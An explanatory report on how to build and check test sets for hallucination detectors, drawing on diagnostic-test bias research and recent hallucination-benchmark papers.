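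Later evidence is less clear. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) repeated the analysis on 487 studies, none of them from the meta-analyses that Lijmer's team had used, and split the case-control designs into two groups. Studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls had DORs 4.9 times as high as cohort studies, but there were only five of them and the interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3. The other 37 case-control studies had DORs only 1.1 times as high, with an interval of 0.4 to 3.4. Most likely, using extreme cases inflates the DOR, and recruiting cases and controls separately matters much less. But the intervals are so wide that both results are compatible with no effect and with a threefold effect.

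The size of the bias also depends on the test. *Diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for the diagnosis of Chikungunya virus infection* pools studies of antibody tests for a mosquito-borne virus. For tests that look for IgM, an antibody that appears early in an infection, sensitivity was 93.1% in case-control studies and 83.2% in studies with full or partial cohorts. For tests of IgG, a longer-lasting antibody, sensitivity was practically the same in both, at 95.0% and 94.3%. Specificity was higher in the case-control studies for both kinds of test. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* (2013) found consistent evidence that case-control design has an effect. It also found that the biases it examined generally affected sensitivity more than specificity.

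These results all compare different studies, which may differ in more than their choice of patients. Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, avoided this problem by changing only the selection of cases. They ran several COVID-19 antibody tests on 856 blood samples from a survey of one German county. Their reference was how well each sample stopped a harmless stand-in for the virus from infecting cells. They then removed the 241 samples with borderline reference values and repeated the calculations. They had fixed the borderline range beforehand and ran the comparison only once.

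With the borderline samples removed, the four main tests gained roughly 2, 7, 9 and 10 percentage points of sensitivity, and one reached 100%. The blood, the tests and the reference method were the same throughout. The new results closely resembled the manufacturers' published figures. This is the clearest evidence that dropping doubtful scenarios can raise measured sensitivity, and it suggests that an effect of several points is normal even for good tests.

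Selecting positives and controls separately does no harm if both groups come from the same population. Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues (2008), in *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*, started from 1,295 consecutive patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg, of whom 289 had one. They kept all 289 and drew random samples of controls from the other 1,006, using several sample sizes and drawing 100 samples of each size. Once they weighted the controls to make up for the ones left out, the average results matched those for the full group. In both, for example, 30% of the patients with an abnormal blood test had a clot. The controls were people with a swollen or painful leg, whom doctors find hard to tell apart from clot patients.

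### Planted and natural hallucinations

Test writers who want more cases than they can write by hand often have a language model produce them. To get hallucinated answers, they tell a model to answer a question wrongly. This takes little effort, and each answer comes with a label because the model was told to make it wrong. They can also let models answer normally and have people find the errors.

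Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, compared the two approaches. They began with a list of seven properties that a benchmark for hallucination detectors should have:

- hallucinations that models produced naturally
- test labels that people have verified
- long source texts
- training labels with realistic mistakes in them
- both contradictions of the source and additions that the source does not support
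- answers from several models
- several subject areas

None of the 23 existing benchmarks they examined met all seven requirements, so they built one that does, TRIVIA+, with 3,224 labelled answers. A benchmark can meet all seven without its cases being a representative sample of any real users' questions.

They then trained a detector on each of three benchmarks in turn by fine-tuning Mistral 7B, a small open model, on labelled examples. They also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which received only a prompt and no training for the task. Their main measure was F1, which combines precision and recall:

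F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On TRIVIA+, the fine-tuned detector had 58.1% precision and 77.2% recall, which gives an F1 of 66.3%. F1 is always closer to the lower of the two, so flagging nearly everything cannot make up for poor precision.

| Benchmark | Origin of the hallucinations | Fine-tuned detector: F1 | Fine-tuned detector: AUROC | Prompted Claude: F1 | Prompted Claude: AUROC |
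|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | GPT-3.5, told to answer wrongly | 99.6% | 0.999 | 82.5% | 0.815 |
| RAGTruth | Normal answers from six models | 67.1% | 0.871 | 61.7% | 0.825 |
| TRIVIA+ | Normal answers from three models | 66.3% | 0.777 | 69.4% | 0.766 |

The fine-tuned detector looks almost perfect on planted hallucinations and mediocre on natural ones. Some of the drop in F1 occurs because F1 rises with the share of answers that are hallucinated, which is 50% in HaluEval and 35% in TRIVIA+. A program that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 67% on HaluEval and 52% on TRIVIA+. But AUROC, which does not depend on that share, also falls, from 0.999 to 0.871 and 0.777.

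The benchmarks also differ in the length of their source texts, which average 344 characters in HaluEval and 9,300 in TRIVIA+. Longer texts make the task harder, but length cannot explain most of the gap, because the fine-tuned detector reached an F1 of only 72.5% on TRIVIA+ questions with texts under 1,000 characters. HaluEval is also several times larger than the other two benchmarks, which gave the detector more training data, but Chen and colleagues did not test how much this contributed.

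Planted hallucinations were not easier for prompted Claude, whose AUROC was slightly lower on HaluEval than on RAGTruth. They were very easy only for the fine-tuned detector, which had trained on thousands of other errors planted in the same way. This suggests that it had learned to recognise the planting. (The next section covers such clues in generated text.) A company choosing between the two detectors on HaluEval would have picked the fine-tuned one, which led by 17 points of F1. On TRIVIA+ it trailed by 3 points, even though Chen and colleagues had set its threshold on the test data, which they acknowledge may inflate its score.

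TRIVIA+ also has a selection problem. People can label only so many answers, and most answers from a good model are sound, so Chen and colleagues looked for questions that were likely to produce errors. They asked a large commercial model questions from existing datasets and kept those where its answer scored below 0.1 against the reference answer on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1. They then asked two smaller models the same questions.

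This filter raises the share of hallucinations, so the 35% doesn't measure how often models hallucinate in normal use. It also removes subtle errors. If the reference answer is "Claims must reach the finance team within 30 days" and the model writes "60 days", eight of the nine words match and the filter discards the case. The filter also skews the controls, because a sound answer passes only if its wording is very different from the reference, for example a long explanation where the reference is a single name.

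Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have under-represented subtle errors. In defence of their sample, they note that AUROC differed by at most about 0.05 between answers with an overlap below 0.01 and answers between 0.01 and 0.1. But both groups are below the cut-off, so the comparison cannot show how detectors would perform on errors with high overlap. Natural hallucinations are more realistic than planted ones, but a collection of them can still be skewed.

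These experiments concern hallucinated answers, while the company's detector looks for bad inputs. But a deleted hotel limit or an inserted second policy is also a planted flaw, and a detector that finds those may not do as well on gaps and conflicts that arose by accident.

### Where hand-written cases are useful

Hand-written scenarios are still useful, mainly because they cover situations too rare to turn up in a sample. Suppose one question in 5,000 is about a chemical spill, and the company has two safety sheets that give opposite instructions. A random sample of 500 questions has about a 10% chance of containing at least one such question. If a wrong answer could injure somebody, the developers should write the case themselves.

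Medical researchers face the same difficulty with rare conditions. Hyde and colleagues, in an abstract printed in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* (Gopalakrishna, Langendam and colleagues, 2017), defend using a case-control design to compare two hearing tests for children starting school. Hearing loss is so rare at that age that the team felt they had to recruit affected children separately. They argue that the resulting bias matters less when comparing two tests than when stating the accuracy of one, presumably because easy cases raise the measured accuracy of both. One test had a sensitivity of 94.2% and a specificity of 82.2%, while the other had a sensitivity of 89.0% and a specificity of 86.5%. They advise caution about the exact size of these differences.

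By that argument, the company could use its 20 scenarios to check whether a new version of the detector is better than the old one, but not to announce the 95% figure. The HaluEval results show that the argument has limits. Scores on planted cases overstated one detector's performance far more than the other's, and ranked the two in the wrong order.

Hand-written cases also make good regression tests, which are fixed checks that developers rerun after every change to make sure that what used to work still does. The conflict that the detector missed belongs in this set, along with every failure that users report later. Developers keep working until all of these cases pass, so the expected score is 100%, and the score does not estimate the detector's accuracy. A score of 19 out of 20 means that the detector has one known fault.

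### A procedure for choosing cases

The company should first define the population, the full set of inputs that its accuracy figure is supposed to describe. This could be "every question that staff in any office sent to the assistant between September and November, with the passages it retrieved at the time". The company should save the passages with the questions, because a later edit to a document can turn a bad input into a sound one. A company that has not launched its assistant can collect questions from helpdesk emails or a small pilot instead of logs.

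The company should next write down its inclusion rules, before anyone sees how the detector does on the cases. The rules might exclude greetings and the developers' own trial questions, and say how to treat repeated questions. They should keep doubtful cases in the test, marked so that readers can see the results with and without them. They should also cover cases where the detector returns no verdict. For medical tests, Pavlou and colleagues recommend counting an unclear result as a miss if the patient has the disease and as a false alarm if not. Chen and colleagues were more lenient with a detector that ran out of memory on 14% to 22% of the TRIVIA+ answers, and gave those answers a neutral score of 0.5. Leaving them out would have removed the longest texts, which were also the hardest for the other detectors.

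Then the company draws its sample from the logs, either at random or by taking every eligible question in order for a set period. Both methods stop people from picking the cases they like. Pavlou and colleagues describe a study of emergency clinicians who used ultrasound to look for blood clots in the leg. It enrolled every eligible patient in turn and found a sensitivity of 70%, while other studies that did not enroll patients this way reported 100%. Sampling only the answers that users complained about would also be a mistake, though it might lower the detector's measured performance. Rutjes and colleagues found that studies that chose patients because a doctor had referred them for the test reported diagnostic odds ratios about half as high as studies that chose them by symptoms.

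If bad inputs are rare, a plain random sample wastes most of the labelling effort on sound ones. It is more efficient to sample flagged and unflagged inputs at different rates, then weight the results to correct for the difference. Einhauser and colleagues built their set of 856 blood samples this way. They used nearly all of the 432 that had tested positive on at least one antibody test, added 426 of the thousands that had tested negative on all of them, and weighted the results to represent the whole survey.

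Suppose the company's logs contain 10,000 questions and the detector flags 600 of them. The company has people label half of the flagged questions and one in 20 of the others, without telling them which were flagged.

| | In the logs | Labelled | Bad inputs found | Weight | Estimated bad inputs in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 300 | 210 | 2 | 420 |
| Not flagged | 9,400 | 470 | 14 | 20 | 280 |

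The weight is 1 divided by the share of questions labelled. The estimated sensitivity is 420/(420 + 280), or 60%. Without the weights it would appear to be 210/(210 + 14), or 94%, because the labelled sample contains half of the detector's successes but only a twentieth of its misses. The weighted estimate depends heavily on the 14 misses, each of which counts as 20. If the company had labelled only flagged questions, it would have found no misses.

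Hand-written cases for rare and dangerous situations go into a separate stratum with its own results. They can't be weighted into the log sample, because nobody knows how often such inputs occur. If the company mixed them in, the overall sensitivity would depend on how many of these cases people had written.

Someone other than the developers should write these cases, ideally people who answer such questions for a living, like HR and finance staff. They need the list of scenario categories and the documents, but they should not see the detector's prompt or its past results. A writer who knows that the prompt mentions "two different limits" is likely to either write a scenario with two different limits or deliberately avoid one.

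Finally, the company splits its cases into a development set and a final test set. The developers can use the development set freely to revise the prompt and choose the threshold. Someone outside the team keeps the test set from them until the detector is finished. Related cases, including matched pairs, have to stay on the same side of the split. If five employees asked about the hotel limit in Lyon and three of their questions are in the development set, the other two are hardly new to the detector. Chen and colleagues split their training and validation data by source text for this reason, so that no text appeared in both.

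The team opens the final set once, runs the detector with its threshold already fixed, and publishes the result whatever it is. If the developers then use the errors to improve the detector, that set becomes development data, and they need new cases to measure performance again. The 20 original scenarios are already development data. The log sample is easy to replace because staff keep asking questions, so the next three months of logs can supply the next final set.

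## Clues in the test set that let a detector score well without detecting anything

Suppose the company's developers use a language model to write 100 questions that the staff documents can answer and 100 that they can't. The model makes questions unanswerable by requiring more detail than the documents give, so all 100 unanswerable questions contain the word "exact", as in "What was the exact cost of the new chairs in Lyon?" None of the answerable questions contain it. A program that flags every question containing "exact" would classify all 200 correctly without using the documents. In real use, it would fail to flag "what's the hotel limit in lyon" when the documents don't give the limit, and it would wrongly flag "What is the exact hotel limit in Lyon?" when they do.

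A missing word can be a clue too. If the answerable questions all came from dated reports ("How many people did we employ in 2023?") and the unanswerable ones didn't, a rule that flags questions without a date would also score well.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the test set but has nothing to do with the problem the detector is supposed to find. A detector that learns from labelled examples will use whatever separates the two groups, including shortcuts. The detector that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on HaluEval probably learned a shortcut.

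### A word-overlap baseline

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tried to measure how much of the published progress in hallucination detection comes from such clues. It tested 22 detection methods across 12 open models and six datasets. It ran all 22 methods on Llama 3.3 70B, but only a few methods on the other 11 models, using two of the datasets.

Four of the datasets are "teacher-forced", meaning the model reads a ready-made answer instead of writing one. They are HaluEval, MedHallu (medical questions), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and a set of legal questions. According to the paper, their prompts contain both the correct answer and the hallucinated one. *HaluEval* (2023) describes how ChatGPT wrote several hallucinated answers and then picked the most plausible one.

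To find out how far the text alone gives the label away, Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a baseline called TxtEmb, which never looks at the model:

s(*r*) = cos(tfidf(*r*_hal), tfidf(*r*_ref))

Here *r*_hal is the hallucinated answer and *r*_ref is the reference answer. The function tfidf turns a text into a list of numbers, one per word, which are larger for words that are frequent in that text and rare in the others. The cosine of two such lists is 1 if the texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share no words. If the reference is "€140 a night", the answer "€140 a night" scores 1 and "Staff may claim 180 euros" scores 0.

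The paper flags a result as contaminated if the method's AUROC is within 0.05 of the word-overlap baseline's on the same dataset, because a method that reads a model's activations but does no better than word overlap has shown no additional ability.

The table compares the baseline's AUROC with those of two probes. SAPLMA (2023) reads the activations of one layer at the last word of the answer. DRIFT, the paper's own probe, reads how the activations change across four layers.

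| Dataset | Word-overlap baseline | SAPLMA | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Legal questions | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| MedHallu | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| HaluBench | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| RAGTruth | not applicable | 0.46 | 0.47 |

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also ran DRIFT on HaluEval questions with freely generated answers, and its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. The clue may not account for the whole drop, because natural errors may also be harder to spot than planted ones. Even so, a detector that scores 0.62 is far from reliable.

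The paper treats the last two datasets, HaluBench and RAGTruth, as free of the clue because their answers are supposedly freely generated. On HaluBench, the two probes reached about 0.91 and averaged 0.88 across the 12 models. The paper describes most of the other methods as near chance there, although several score 0.67 in its results table. On RAGTruth, it reports scores between 0.43 and 0.57 for every method. It concludes that benchmark construction explains much of the field's reported progress, and that RAGTruth remains unsolved for detectors that read activations.

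### How well the paper's own evidence holds up

The general warning about HaluEval is right, but several of the paper's specific results are weaker than they look.

The baseline needs the reference answer, which no detector has in real use. Its high score shows that answers can be graded by counting the words they share with the reference, but not that a hallucinated answer can be recognized from its wording alone. The formula also compares only the hallucinated answer with the reference, so it is unclear how the baseline scored the correct answers.

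On HaluEval, the rule would flag any good detector, whether or not it uses the clue. The baseline scores 0.98 there, so even a perfect detector would be only 0.02 ahead. The paper also applies the rule unevenly. It doesn't flag DRIFT's 0.96 on HaluEval, which it presents as the best uncontaminated result, but it flags another method's TruthfulQA result, which beats the baseline by 0.18.

Some of the numbers conflict. The text puts the baseline at about 0.50 on freely generated answers, but the results table lists 0.77 for HaluBench. The table also has two RAGTruth scores outside the stated range: 0.78 for a method that measures how much activations vary between repeated answers, and 0.39 for another probe. SAPLMA's 0.54 on HaluEval is also odd, because a trained probe ought to find an easy clue if HaluEval contains one. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in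 Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports 0.997 to 0.998 on HaluEval for trained probes of the same design with three smaller models.

Aiersilan's scores don't show that the probes recognise truth either, because the comparison included no text-only detector. But the study does explain why some methods score near chance on ready-made answers. It paired each question with one right and one wrong answer, and showed the model one answer at a time. Detectors based on repeated answers asked the model the question again, so their outputs did not depend on the answer being judged. They scored between 0.43 and 0.54. At least one method in *PARALLAX*, INSIDE, works this way, so its 0.50 on HaluEval is little evidence of how well it would judge a model's own answers.

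Five of the six datasets contain about 500 cases, so the 80/20 split the paper describes would leave about 100 for testing. By the usual formula for the error of an AUROC, a useless detector would score between 0.38 and 0.62 on 95% of RAGTruth samples of 100 cases, so the reported scores of 0.43 to 0.57 are consistent with either a weak signal or none. However, it isn't clear that the scores rest on 100 cases. The paper's 95% confidence interval for DRIFT on HaluBench is 0.889 to 0.938, about the width expected from 500 test cases, whereas 100 would give roughly 0.86 to 0.97.

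The significance test is also too coarse. A permutation test shuffles the labels many times and counts how often the detector scores as well on shuffled labels as on the real ones. If *b* of *m* shuffles do at least as well, the p-value is

p = (*b* + 1)/(*m* + 1)

Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 30 shuffles in their permutation tests, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/31, or 0.032. That is low enough for one method on one dataset at the usual 0.05 level. But if 22 useless methods were tested independently, there would be about an even chance that at least one reached 0.032 by luck. The standard correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/22, which takes at least 439 shuffles to reach. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that no method beat chance on RAGTruth, but with 30 shuffles none could have passed the corrected test.

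### Where HaluBench's wrong answers came from

The 0.91 on HaluBench is the paper's main evidence that probes detect something real. It supports that claim only if HaluBench is free of the clue that spoiled HaluEval, but HaluBench consists mostly of HaluEval.

The test set described in *Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024) has roughly 15,000 cases. Of these, 10,000 come from HaluEval, 900 from RAGTruth, and the other 4,000 from four older question sets. For half of those 4,000, GPT-4o was given the correct answer and told to make it wrong with a subtle change. Only the RAGTruth cases, about 6% of the total, contain answers that models wrote freely. If Hussain and Kantarcioglu drew their 500 cases from this set at random, about two thirds came from HaluEval.

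Patronus AI, which made HaluBench, found the problem while working with Nomic, a maker of data-mapping software. Nomic's *Evaluating LLM Hallucination Benchmarks with Embeddings* maps the answers so that those with similar meanings lie close together. Hallucinated and sound answers formed separate clusters, so a classifier could do well on HaluBench without reading the question or the passage. The pattern came only from the HaluEval part. In the parts that Patronus had made, Nomic saw no link between an answer's text and its label, though looking at a map is a weaker check than training a classifier.

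Two of the paper's results fit this explanation. DRIFT needed only 20 labelled examples to reach its full performance on HaluBench, which suggests that the two groups differ in some simple way. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained DRIFT on one dataset and tested it on another, training on HaluEval and testing on HaluBench scored 0.725, while no other pairing exceeded 0.61.

DRIFT beat the word-overlap baseline on HaluBench by 0.14, so it uses more than shared words. It could be using length or style, or detecting real errors. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) provides some evidence for the second explanation. Its probes were trained only on RAGTruth, where nobody had planted errors, and still scored 0.84 to 0.94 on HaluEval's question-answering part. The 0.91 therefore probably reflects both, and running DRIFT on HaluBench without the HaluEval cases would help to separate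 them.

### Why other studies find a signal on RAGTruth

Methods that read activations often assume that a model's internal state differs when it is making something up. Testing that assumption requires activations from the model that wrote the answer. RAGTruth's answers came from GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and three Llama 2 models, none of which is among the 12 models in *PARALLAX*. *PARALLAX* therefore used activations from models reading answers that other models had written. New answers from the 12 models would not have solved this, because the expert labels apply only to the original answers.

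A model that only reads the answers can still detect errors on RAGTruth. Rathmayr and colleagues had four open models read the answers and trained a probe on each model's activations. The probes scored 0.879 to 0.894 on 2,700 test answers. Parchiev and colleagues report 0.83 to 0.88 for their best probes, depending on the task. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) also finds a signal by having separate models read the answers.

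The difference is most likely due to the amount of training data. Rathmayr and colleagues had 15,090 labelled answers, with at most 5,120 numbers per answer. With all 5,120 numbers and default settings, the probe on their largest model still memorised much of the training set, scoring 0.9995 on it and only 0.80 on new answers. Compressing the input to 512 numbers raised the score on new answers to 0.894. DRIFT used 400 labelled answers, with 49,164 numbers for each, which made memorisation much easier. Activation-based detectors can therefore do well on RAGTruth, though perhaps not with 400 training examples.

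The higher scores could also depend on shortcuts. On RAGTruth, answer length alone gives an AUROC of 0.664. When Rathmayr and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, their best probe fell from 0.894 to 0.881, so length explains little of its performance. Some of the models that wrote RAGTruth's answers also hallucinate much more than others, so a probe can raise its score by recognising which model wrote an answer. The same probe averaged 0.857 when scored separately on each model's answers, which is still well above chance.

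### Five controls that any team can run

The company's 20 scenarios are too few to train even a simple classifier, so the first two controls below need a larger set, such as the 200 generated questions or the development cases from the logs. The other three also work better with more cases.

A **text-only classifier** is a logistic regression that gives each word a weight and adds up the weighted TF-IDF values. Its input is the question and passages for an input detector, and the answer alone for an output detector. The cases are divided into five parts, with related cases kept together. The classifier is trained on four parts and scores the fifth, and this is repeated until every case has a score. The AUROC is then computed from those scores.

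This classifier uses only which words occur, so it can't check whether a passage contains the fact a question asks for. On a clean test for missing facts, it should score near 0.5. If it scores 0.90 and the detector scores 0.92, the test gives almost no evidence that the detector does more than count words. If it scores 0.60 and the detector scores 0.92, simple word clues don't explain most of the detector's result. The words with the largest weights show what to fix. In the company's 200 questions, "exact" would top the list, and the developers could rewrite the questions and run the classifier again.

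Some words are real evidence, so a high score from a word-counting classifier isn't always a sign of a fault in the test set. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), such a classifier scored 0.90 to 0.98 on toxic messages, where slurs are a sign of toxicity, and on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safety rules. It scored 0.83 on classifying a text's tone as positive or negative, compared with 0.97 for a method that used activations, because word counts handle phrases like "not bad", which is praise, poorly.

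A tougher version adds cases in which the clue points the wrong way, such as answerable questions that contain "exact". *Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 misleading requests to test probes that predict what a request requires of a model. The probes got the targeted property right 79% of the time, versus about 62% for the stronger text-based classifiers.

A question-only classifier applies the same procedure to the questions without the passages or answers. A question about the Lyon hotel limit should not indicate whether the handbook contains that limit, so a good score means that the questions contain clues. In matched pairs that share a question, this classifier gives both cases the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. A high score is no cause for concern when the detector is meant to find subjective questions, because the subjectivity is in the question itself.

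*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced a dataset with more than 50,000 unanswerable questions, which people wrote to resemble answerable ones because automatically generated ones were too easy to identify. This seems to have reduced the clues. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) found that models shown only the question correctly predicted whether it was answerable 63% of the time on this dataset, and more than 70% of the time on two sets of questions from people looking for information. Some questions in those two sets contained phrases such as "which of the following" with no list after them. That clue came from real users, so it could be useful to a detector that serves similar users, but it would be a shortcut for a detector whose users never submit incomplete quiz questions.

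The control also works for detectors that predict whether a model will answer correctly. Seo, Lee and Yeo (*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, 2025) gave only the questions to a very small language model and trained a classifier on its output to predict the errors of Llama 3 8B. Although the classifier's input contained nothing from Llama, it reached an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets. It could learn, for instance, that Llama did worse on some subjects, or that yes-or-no questions are easy to guess.

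On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, a probe on Llama's own activations scored 0.89 and the question-only classifier scored 0.83. When Seo and colleagues put different subjects in the training and test data, the scores fell to 0.70 and 0.58. The probe's lead grew from 0.06 to 0.13, so it did pick up something about Llama, but its original 0.89 came mostly from information in the questions.

A **length rule** scores each answer by its word count and needs no training. An AUROC far above 0.5 is a warning that the positive cases tend to be longer, and one far below 0.5 is a warning that they tend to be shorter. Length is a common clue in hallucination datasets. In the financial questions of *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026), hallucinated answers average 76.5 words and the others average 35.0. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that length alone often matched or beat more sophisticated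 detectors, though part of the link between length and hallucination can come from how the answers are labeled.

If answer length alone scores well, evaluators should compare the detector's scores among answers of similar length, as Rathmayr and colleagues did. A detector that keeps its AUROC within these groups doesn't depend on length. Evaluators should also test length alone on each type of question separately. In *HalluCXR* (2026), which covers AI descriptions of chest X-rays, length had an AUROC of 0.78 overall but 0.45 on narrow questions with short answers.

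Another option is to change the cases. *HalluMix* (2025) had a language model expand one-word answers into full sentences. But it also made hallucinated summaries by attaching real summaries to unrelated documents. A program could catch these by checking whether the summary and the document share any words. The company also has to watch for new clues when it changes its cases. Deleting the needed fact from a passage makes every positive case shorter than its control, which is another reason to include controls that have lost an irrelevant sentence.

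**Shuffled labels.** One check is to assign the labels to the cases at random, repeat every step that used them, including training and the choice of layer or threshold, and score the result against the shuffled labels. Over at least several hundred shuffles, the average AUROC should be about 0.5. A clearly higher average means the procedure is leaking information from the test set. For example, a team that tries 10 unrelated detectors on 10 positives and 10 controls, then reports the best, would average about 0.70 on shuffled labels.

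The shuffled scores also give the p-value described above. But this control can't reveal shortcuts, because shuffling breaks the link between the label and the word "exact" along with every other link, so a detector that relies entirely on "exact" would pass with a very low p-value.

Evaluators can check whether a detector relies on wording by rewording every case without changing its meaning, running the unchanged detector on the new versions, and comparing the verdicts case by case. Translating a text into another language and back is an easy way to reword it. A person should check a sample to make sure the labels still hold, because a paraphrase can change the facts, for example by turning "up to €140" into "about €140". Positives and controls need to be paraphrased in the same way, or the style of the paraphrase becomes a new clue.

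If the detector flags 90 of 100 positive cases before rewording and 62 afterwards, it was relying on the wording. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the total, so the team should also count how many verdicts changed. *Constrained Paraphrase Consistency for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) builds this check into training by teaching a detector to give the same verdict on a text and its back-translation, and reports better F1 scores across 11 datasets. If few verdicts change, the detector doesn't depend on particular words, but it may still depend on features that survive rewording, such as length, topic or the number of passages.

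## Deciding which cases count as positive: labels, human annotators and LLM judges

The checks for shortcuts all assume that the reference labels, which evaluators score the detector against, are correct. These labels depend on the definition of a positive case and on who or what applies it. Changing either can shift a detector's score as much as changing the detector would.

### Five replies, three definitions

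Suppose an assistant that works from the staff handbook gives the five replies below, and people label them under three definitions of a hallucination.

| Reply | Any factual error | Confident error | Unsupported by the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Parental leave requires 60 days' notice." (The handbook states 30.) | yes | yes | yes |
| "I'm not sure, but it may be 60 days." | yes | no | yes |
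| "I don't know the deadline for claims." (The handbook gives it.) | no | no | no |
| "The Lyon office is near the station." (True, but not in the handbook.) | no | no | yes |
| "The hotel limit in Lyon is €140." (The handbook states this, but the limit has since risen.) | yes | yes | no |

A detector that flags every unsupported statement matches the last column, so it is 100% accurate under that column's definition. If a hallucination is any factual error, the detector wrongly flags the remark about the station and misses the outdated hotel limit, so its accuracy is 60%. If only confident errors count, it also wrongly flags the hedged reply, and its accuracy falls to 40%.

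Researchers use all three definitions. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. It found that 40% define a hallucination as any factual error, 35% as a confident error, 21% as output unfaithful to a source, and 4% as output that contradicts itself.

Janiak and colleagues count refusals as hallucinations in *The Illusion of Progress*. In one of their runs, Llama 3.1 8B refused 692 of 3,610 questions, and these refusals made up about a quarter of the answers they counted as hallucinations. In the handbook example, counting refusals as hallucinations along with factual errors would lower the detector's accuracy from 60% to 40%.

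### Separating doubt from confident error

Kim and colleagues argue that only confident errors should count as hallucinations, because a reader who sees "I'm not sure" knows to check the answer. In their survey of 24 first authors, 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work had done so.

The paper then sorts the errors by retesting the model. Evaluators rephrase the question without adding hints, and also vary the instructions and the randomness of the output. If the model ever gives the right answer, the original error is a "semantic illusion", meaning the model could produce the answer but didn't. If the model is always wrong and never expresses doubt, the error is a "confabulation". If it is always wrong but expresses doubt at least once, the question goes under "expressed uncertainty" and doesn't count as a hallucination.

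Kim and colleagues applied these labels to factual questions that two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, answered without documents. Seven published uncertainty-based detectors gave an average hallucination score of 0.61 to expressed uncertainty, 0.54 to confabulations and 0.43 to semantic illusions. They missed 23%, 34% and 36% of these respectively. Kim and colleagues conclude that such detectors mostly pick up expressed uncertainty, so a detector can look good by flagging answers that already express doubt.

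The labels don't fully support that conclusion, because each one belongs to a question, not to the answer that the detector judged. If a model confidently gives a false answer to the original question but admits doubt under another wording, the question still counts as expressed uncertainty. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know", the share of errors in that category rose from 2% to 32%, and confabulations fell from 36% to 4%. The detectors were given only the original question, so many of the answers they flagged in the enlarged category were probably confident falsehoods, correctly flagged. It is safer to conclude that these detectors respond to questions on which the model tends to express doubt, and do worse on errors about which it never does. With the extra instruction, they missed half of the remaining confabulations.

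The labels also depend on how many rewordings the evaluators try. Kim and colleagues recommend about ten paraphrases, with the model set to little or no randomness. Labels from ten paraphrases agreed well with labels from 30, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8. (Kappa is 0 when two sets of labels agree only as often as chance would produce, and 1 when they agree perfectly.)

Even ten paraphrases can fail to elicit an answer that the model is able to give. For the median semantic illusion, Llama answered only 13% of the 30 paraphrases correctly. If each paraphrase has an independent 13% chance of success, all ten fail 25% of the time (0.87¹⁰), and the question looks like a confabulation. Adding paraphrases can only move a question out of that category, so the measured share of confabulations is an upper limit. Kim and colleagues advise evaluators to publish how their labels changed as they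 added paraphrases.

### How word overlap mislabels answers

People verified the test labels in TRIVIA+, but few teams can afford that for tens of thousands of answers. Many studies have instead labelled answers automatically by comparing their words with a reference answer, most often with a version of ROUGE called ROUGE-L:

ROUGE-L = 2*L* / (*m* + *n*)

Here *m* and *n* are the numbers of words in the answer and the reference, and *L* is the number of words in the longest series that appears in both in the same order, not necessarily side by side. Janiak and colleagues followed earlier work in labelling an answer as hallucinated if it scored below 0.3. An appendix to the first version of *The Illusion of Progress* gives examples of how this labelling rule goes wrong. The scores in the table come from applying the formula to these examples.

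| Question | Reference | Model's answer | ROUGE-L | Resulting label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When was *Pride and Prejudice* written? | 1813 | Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813. | 2/13 = 0.15 | Hallucinated |
| What is one element a topographic map shows? | Relief | Elevation | 0/2 = 0 | Hallucinated |
| How many episodes does season 14 of *Grey's Anatomy* have? | 24 episodes | 23 episodes | 2/4 = 0.50 | Correct |

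All three labels are wrong, if "elevation" is accepted as another way to say "relief". The *Pride and Prejudice* answer fails only because it is a full sentence. ROUGE labels depend partly on length, because when the reference is a single word, no answer of more than five words can reach 0.3, even if it is correct.

Janiak and colleagues compared ROUGE with an LLM judge, a language model that assesses an answer given the question and the reference. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Three people independently labelled 200 answers that Mistral 7B had given to questions from Google searches. The annotators agreed well, with a kappa of 0.799. The following counts are consistent with the published precision, recall and kappa of both methods.

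| Labelling method | Wrong answers marked wrong (of 70) | Right answers marked wrong (of 130) | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L below 0.3 | 67 | 100 |  0.142 |
| GPT-4o-mini judge | 67 | 24 | 0.723 |

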